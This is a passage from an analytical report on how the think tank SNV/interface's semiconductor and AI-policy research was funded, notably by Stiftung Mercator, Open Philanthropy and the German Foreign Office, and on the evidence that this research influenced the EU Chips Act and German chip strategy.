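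Lee and Kleinhans found that China had made limited progress in catching up across the industry as a whole, despite decades of official support. They also found that Europe already relied heavily on Chinese companies for some production steps. The report's sequel, MERICS's *China's rise in semiconductors and Europe*, repeats this finding. The Diplomat's *Mapping China’s place in the global semiconductor industry* (2021), an article about the report, warned that separating the supply chains would be very expensive and noted that new Chinese factories could help ease the global shortage.

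The method can show that a policy would improve security but reduce resilience. Lee and Kleinhans deliberately leave it to the reader to decide which should come first.

### Counting research papers

The study that Mercator helped to pay for, *Who is developing the chips of the future?* (2021), examined chip research. Politicians were concentrating on where companies make chips, and SNV wanted to know who develops them. Its data science unit and geopolitics team counted papers at three leading chip conferences from 1995 to 2020. According to eeNews Europe, they took the records from the engineers' association IEEE and left out keynotes and invited papers.

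A country received one point for every paper with at least one author at an institution there. If researchers from Belgium, the United States and Japan wrote a paper together, each country got a full point, and the EU got one as well. The method is simple and easy to check, but a single co-author counted as much as a whole team.

The United States and Japan collected 10,338 points over the period, and all other countries together 8,187. The American share stayed high, averaging more than 40%. Japan's fell from almost 40% of papers in 1995 to less than 10% in 2020, while China's rose from about 4% to 10% in the last five years. The EU, including Britain, almost doubled its share to 25%, but European companies had less than a tenth of global chip sales. SNV took this gap as a sign that Europe has trouble turning research into products.

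SNV extended the data to 2022 for a follow-up, *Who is developing the chips of the future?* (2023), which covers 17,518 papers. It separates companies from universities and research institutes and compares two ways of assigning a company to a country, by where the author worked and by where the company has its headquarters. French companies, for example, wrote 190 papers with European research institutes by the first measure and 51 by the second, mainly because STMicroelectronics does much of its research in France but has its legal headquarters in Switzerland.

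The follow-up changed one of the original conclusions. In 2021 SNV compared 1995 with 2020 and reported that international collaboration had grown substantially. The year-by-year figures show that collaboration grew until about 2010 and then levelled off.

Company papers peaked in 2003, and since about 2010 universities and institutes have contributed more. In 2022 research institutes, led by imec in Belgium and CEA-Leti in France, contributed 36% of the EU's papers, twice as many as European companies. SNV describes this as a decline in the "research power" of European industry. The data cannot establish that, because a company may do more research while publishing less of it, and SNV says it does not know why companies have lost interest in the conferences. The figures are better evidence of the institutes' growing importance.

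### The environmental cost of chips

Hess began another line of work in June 2024 with a study of the ecological footprint of chip production. She identified which production steps cause the most emissions and use the most resources, and looked for ways to reduce water pollution and the use of hazardous chemicals. In an article that September she argued that governments should tie chip subsidies to cleaner manufacturing.

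Two follow-ups used company-reported figures, and interface's *Semiconductor Emission Explorer* summarises both. The 2025 publication covers greenhouse gases and energy use from 2015 to 2023 and reports persistent gaps in the data. The 2026 brief reports that direct emissions from chip production fell sharply between 2021 and 2023 but are rising again. It examines whether the rise is partly due to demand for the high-bandwidth memory used alongside AI processors.

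### Who paid for the chip research

The funding acknowledgements give Mercator a small role in the early chip papers:

| Date | Publication | Mercator named | Other funders named |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | The global semiconductor value chain | No | Five government bodies |
| April 2021 | The lack of semiconductor manufacturing in Europe | No | The same five |
| June 2021 | Mapping China's semiconductor ecosystem | No | German Foreign Office |
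| June 2021 | Who is developing the chips of the future? | Yes, for the data science unit | The same five |
| June 2023 | Who is developing the chips of the future? Reloaded | No | None |
| October 2023 | Chip Diplomacy | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| June 2024 | Chip Production's Ecological Footprint | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| July 2024 | The Missing Strategy in Europe's Chip Ambitions | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
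| October 2026 | Tech Sovereignty and the EU's Chips Act 2.0 in Practice | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The five government bodies were the German Foreign Office, the Swedish and Finnish foreign ministries, the Dutch economics ministry and Finland's emergency supply agency. Mercator was also indirectly connected to the China report through its funding of MERICS, but the acknowledgement credits only the German Foreign Office.

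Mercator's support for the data science unit is better documented. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Data Science* credits Mercator alone with making the work possible. The unit analysed patents, job platforms, conference papers and large collections of text for SNV's other teams.

The data science unit is probably the AI analysis unit ("KI-Analyseeinheit") in Mercator's 2020 list of grants, but no document found connects the two names. The dates fit, since the data science unit's head, Pegah Maham, gave a talk in July 2021 on how to build a data science unit for policy work, an event listed in Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Data Science*. DLD's *Pegah Maham*, a conference biography, gives her field as "Artificial Intelligence & Data Science". The grant's full German title can also mean a unit that uses AI to analyse social questions, which would describe data science quite well. However, Mercator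 could have paid for the data science unit through a separate grant in 2021, a year for which its list of grants is missing.

The data science unit soon had another likely funder besides Mercator. In March 2022 the American funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of €390,528 to SNV, almost four times the sum for the AI analysis unit. Open Philanthropy's *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung — AI Policy Analysis* describes the grant's purpose as data-driven reports on the global chip supply chain and on where AI specialists move, and lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

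The 2023 follow-up on chip research closely fits that description, as do later papers on AI workers, such as "Where is Europe's AI workforce coming from?", which appears in interface's *Data Science*. Open Philanthropy is therefore at least as likely as Mercator to have funded the 2023 study.

According to interface's accounts, Mercator was supporting the chips programme directly by 2024. The accounts also list Coefficient Giving as a funder of both the chips and the data science work. The Korea Foundation gave €46,000 for chips, and the consultancies GOPA and Rhodium paid fees of €47,000 and €39,000. The footprint study and "The Missing Strategy" came out in 2024, so they are the chip papers most likely to have benefited from Mercator's money. The accounts do not divide these sums by publication.

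## Evidence of influence on governments, and of funders on the research

The best evidence that SNV influenced policy comes from the EU's Chips Act. In a paper, SNV urged governments to map the chip industry over the long term, and the Act, adopted in 2023, calls for "strategic mapping". But other bodies were already working on similar ideas, and nothing connects Mercator's money with the paper. There are also signs that funders influenced SNV, mainly through the choice of subjects. The German Foreign Office, for example, helped pay for research addressed to foreign ministries.

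### Listings, citations and invitations

The weakest evidence shows only that people could find the work. Britain's AI Standards Hub lists Lorenz's *AI governance through political fora and standards developing organisations* among its research items, but the listing doesn't indicate that anyone used it. Similarly, press coverage of the chip papers may bring them to officials' attention, but it doesn't show that officials read them.

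A citation in an official document shows that somebody in government read the research. In May 2022, European Commission staff published *A Chips Act for Europe*, a long explanation of the Chips Act. It cites Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Understanding the global chip shortages* (Kleinhans and Hess, 2021) for the fact that a single chip can require up to 1,500 process steps.

The staff probably took more from the paper than this one citation shows. Both documents describe the safety requirements for car chips as "weather resistance, fault tolerance, redundancy, etc.", and both explain a shortage of one packaging material in almost the same sentences. The Commission's footnote on that material begins with a stray "41", which is the number of SNV's note on it. Three market reports that SNV cites also appear in the Commission's footnotes.

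Commission staff used SNV's research, but there is little sign that they took its advice. Their document came out three months after the Commission had proposed the law, so it isn't evidence of what shaped the proposal. Kleinhans and Hess had also warned that subsidising factories would do very little to protect the supply chain against surges in demand or outside shocks, but the Commission used their account of the shortage to defend a law meant to attract new factories.

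German documents contain less evidence of influence. The same month, the Bundestag's research service wrote an overview of the semiconductor industry, *Einzelfragen zur Halbleiterproduktion* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2022). Its opening chapters draw on industry associations, a consultancy and other think tanks, but not on SNV.

Invitations are stronger evidence because they show that politicians wanted to hear from SNV's experts:

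- Kleinhans presented his work on the security of 5G mobile networks to the Bundestag's foreign affairs committee, according to USCC's *Jan-Peter Kleinhans* (2022), a biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission.
- He contributed a paper to a Dutch parliamentary discussion of the Chips Act in May 2022, Kleinhans (2022), in *Roundtable discussion "European Chips Act"*.
- He testified to the US-China commission itself in June 2022.
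- Hess had presented her work to the European Parliament's industry committee by July 2022.

Politicians hear from many experts, though, and an invitation doesn't show whose advice they followed.

SNV's AI project had its closest contact with the German Foreign Office. In his 2021 brief, Lorenz thanks Nico Geide, an official in the ministry's policy planning unit, for sharing insights into policy practice over three years. This shows that information passed from the ministry to SNV, but not that the ministry acted on anything SNV wrote. The brief also describes European foreign policy makers as absent from work on AI standards, so it isn't evidence that they had followed Lorenz's advice to take part. Their absence doesn't show that they had rejected the advice either, because he was only then making the full case for it.

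### Mapping in the Chips Act

In July 2022 Hess and Kleinhans proposed that governments set up a dedicated unit to study the chip industry. For each input, production step and type of chip, the unit would assess who controls the market, how hard it is to enter, and what the technology can do, and it would update its findings every six months. Hess and Kleinhans thought this would cost tens of millions of euros, about a thousandth of what governments planned to spend on subsidies.

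Hess and Kleinhans wanted the unit to help officials foresee the side effects of measures such as export controls before imposing them. When the United States restricted sales to Huawei, other Chinese companies began stockpiling chips in case they were next, which worsened the global shortage. Many of Huawei's chip engineers left for a Chinese rival, UNISOC, whose share of the smartphone chip market rose from 4% to 11% in just over a year.

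The final law contains something similar. One of its recitals, the paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, calls for a coordinated mechanism for "monitoring, strategic mapping, crisis prevention and response", as the text from the Council of the European Union shows. The dates, several of which come from Silicon Saxony's *European Council*, leave room for SNV to have had some influence:

| Date | Event |
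|---|---|
| December 2021 | SNV and MERICS recommend constant mapping of the supply chain |
| 8 February 2022 | The Commission proposes the Chips Act |
| June 2022 | SNV criticises the proposed monitoring |
| July 2022 | SNV proposes a permanent mapping unit |
| 1 December 2022 | The Council, which represents member states, adopts its position |
| 15 February 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position |
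| 2023 | The final law refers to strategic mapping |

Negotiators may well have added the mapping after the Commission made its proposal. When Commission staff summarised this part of the law in May 2022, they mentioned monitoring and crisis response but not mapping. If negotiators did add it later, they did so while SNV was publishing on the subject and had access to the Parliament's industry committee.

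The law followed SNV's advice only in part. Kleinhans and colleagues had argued that governments couldn't usefully monitor the supply chain in fine detail, but monitoring stayed in the law. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #3* called the proposed crisis-response tools ineffective and recommended prevention instead. The recital therefore includes the mapping and prevention SNV wanted, but also the monitoring and crisis-response tools it had criticised. It doesn't mention a dedicated unit, which was the most distinctive part of SNV's proposal.

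Others besides SNV also wanted governments to understand the industry better. Hess and Kleinhans point out that the US government had reviewed its supply chains in 2021, and that the Commission had begun to assess Europe's strategic dependencies. Several EU departments were already doing some mapping, as was a new observatory for critical technologies. They complained that this work was scattered and often improvised. Lawmakers could have arrived at "strategic mapping" from any of these efforts. An amendment that cited SNV, or a negotiator's account of where the phrase came from, would be much better evidence of SNV's influence than the similar wording.

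The July paper names no funder, so it is also unclear who paid for it. Open Philanthropy and the government bodies that funded SNV's early chip research could have contributed. Mercator's best-documented connection to the mapping advice is through MERICS, which co-wrote the December 2021 report. If Mercator's money helped put mapping on the agenda, its much larger grant to MERICS may be partly responsible.

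The practical effect of the mapping is also uncertain. In a text on problems with the Act, the Council of the European Union (2025) mentions "underdeveloped monitoring and crisis response mechanisms". The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would repeal the Act and replace it with the Chips Act 2.0.

### Germany's microelectronics strategy

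SNV's advice also resembles a strategy that the German government sent to parliament in October 2025 (Bundesregierung, 2025). The government wanted to concentrate research funding on chip design and advanced packaging. It wrote that the Chips Act's focus on simply adding production capacity fell short, and that demand from industries that use chips would decide whether factories were busy. Kleinhans had made similar points about design and customers in his 2021 paper on the 2nm factory. Later that year, SNV and MERICS recommended focusing on design and on the final stages of production, which include packaging.

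The government's policy again only partly matches Kleinhans's paper. The government still hoped to attract factories for chips measuring only a few nanometres, whereas Kleinhans preferred factories for less advanced chips. More than four years had also passed since his paper, and Intel had by then cancelled its factory in Magdeburg. The government could have learned much the same lesson about customers from that cancellation.

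Other organisations also pressed for changes. *Mikroelektronik & Halbleiter* (2024), a position paper from Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, called for a chip strategy covering all ministries. At EU level, the Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the European Commission's public consultation for the Chips Act* advised against pursuing independence in manufacturing. In the opening chapters of its strategy, the government cites industry associations, consultancies and its own scientific advisers, but not SNV. The research and economy ministries were mainly responsible for the strategy, while SNV's German government funding came from the Foreign Office.

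### What officials have said

The search found no official statement that SNV's work had changed a decision, which would be the strongest evidence of influence. It did not cover Bundestag hearing records, Foreign Office statements or Germany's strategies on AI and China. The closest evidence found was *Jan-Peter Kleinhans*, a speaker biography from the trade fair productronica, which says his work "informed the EU Chips Act as well as several European governments". Speakers often supply such biographies themselves, and "informed" may refer only to the citation in the Commission's document.

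Crediting Mercator with a change in policy would require showing that it funded the advice and that the advice made a difference. There is good evidence that Mercator funded SNV's advice on AI and foreign policy, but no known change in policy. Some chip policies resemble SNV's advice, but there is no evidence that Mercator funded the relevant papers.

### interface's rules on independence

According to interface, funders have no influence over the topics it chooses or over its experts' methods, proposals and positions. It doesn't use corporate money for individual projects, limits each company's donation to 5% of its total budget, and generally refuses money from companies that its work directly affects.

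The word "generally" allows for exceptions. Siemens gave interface €25,000 in 2024. The donation was well below the limit and not tied to a project, but Siemens has an obvious interest in European chip policy because it owns a leading maker of chip design software. interface states no such limit for foundations or governments, although the Hewlett Foundation gave 24 times as much as Siemens that year.

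Funders can also shape research by choosing which subjects to pay for, even if they don't influence its conclusions. About 46% of the money that interface lists by funder for 2024 was unrestricted. Almost all the rest, including Mercator's contribution, was designated or restricted. interface may well choose a topic first and look for a funder afterwards, which would be consistent with its rule. Even so, a topic that no funder wants to fund would have to compete for the unrestricted money.

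In 2021 five government bodies, most of them from EU member states' foreign ministries, funded the SNV paper in which Kleinhans called the EU's plan for a 2nm factory a bad investment. This is some evidence that SNV does not tailor its conclusions to please its funders, although foreign ministries had less at stake in the plan than economics ministries did.

Funder influence is harder to judge in the case of the AI standards brief. The Foreign Office helped to pay for it, and Lorenz concluded that foreign ministries should play a larger part in standards work. That conclusion suited the Foreign Office, though he also criticised foreign ministries for neglecting the subject. The ministry didn't need to influence his reasoning to get this result, because a project on AI and foreign policy was always likely to find that AI mattered to foreign policy.

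### The Foreign Office and Mercator

The Foreign Office took part in the workshop that started the AI project, shared its experience with the researchers, helped fund them and was one of the ministries they hoped to persuade. It was still funding interface in 2024, when it gave €110,000 for cybersecurity. The 2021 brief includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the Foreign Office or Mercator, but readers can't tell from this whether an author avoided criticism that might have lost the project its next grant.

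A good argument for such closeness is that researchers who talk to officials are more likely to write something useful, because officials know which decisions are coming and what their ministry could realistically do. SNV worked this way, developing its proposals with officials and other people outside the organisation. An adviser with no contacts in the ministry would be more independent but might work on questions that don't interest officials. Working closely with a ministry is easier to defend when it isn't the only funder, and Mercator's money helped SNV avoid relying on the ministry alone.

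Mercator also had its own contacts in the ministry. Its fellow Ludwig Siegele was in the planning staff, where Geide also worked. According to Stiftung Mercator's 2018 report, the fellowships give researchers and professionals time for projects close to the foundation's interests. Mercator also donated €100,000 for the 2019 Munich event on AI, in which Siegele took part. That was almost two-thirds of what it had approved for SNV's first two years of work on technology and foreign policy. Either Siegele or the event could have done as much as SNV to interest the planning staff in AI.

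Mercator published both the donation and the fellowship, and nothing suggests that it hid these connections. In the foreword to the same report, its directors wrote that the foundation faced difficult questions about its role, legitimacy and methods. But they were thinking of political disputes over cultural identity, and didn't discuss the foundation's access to the Foreign Office.
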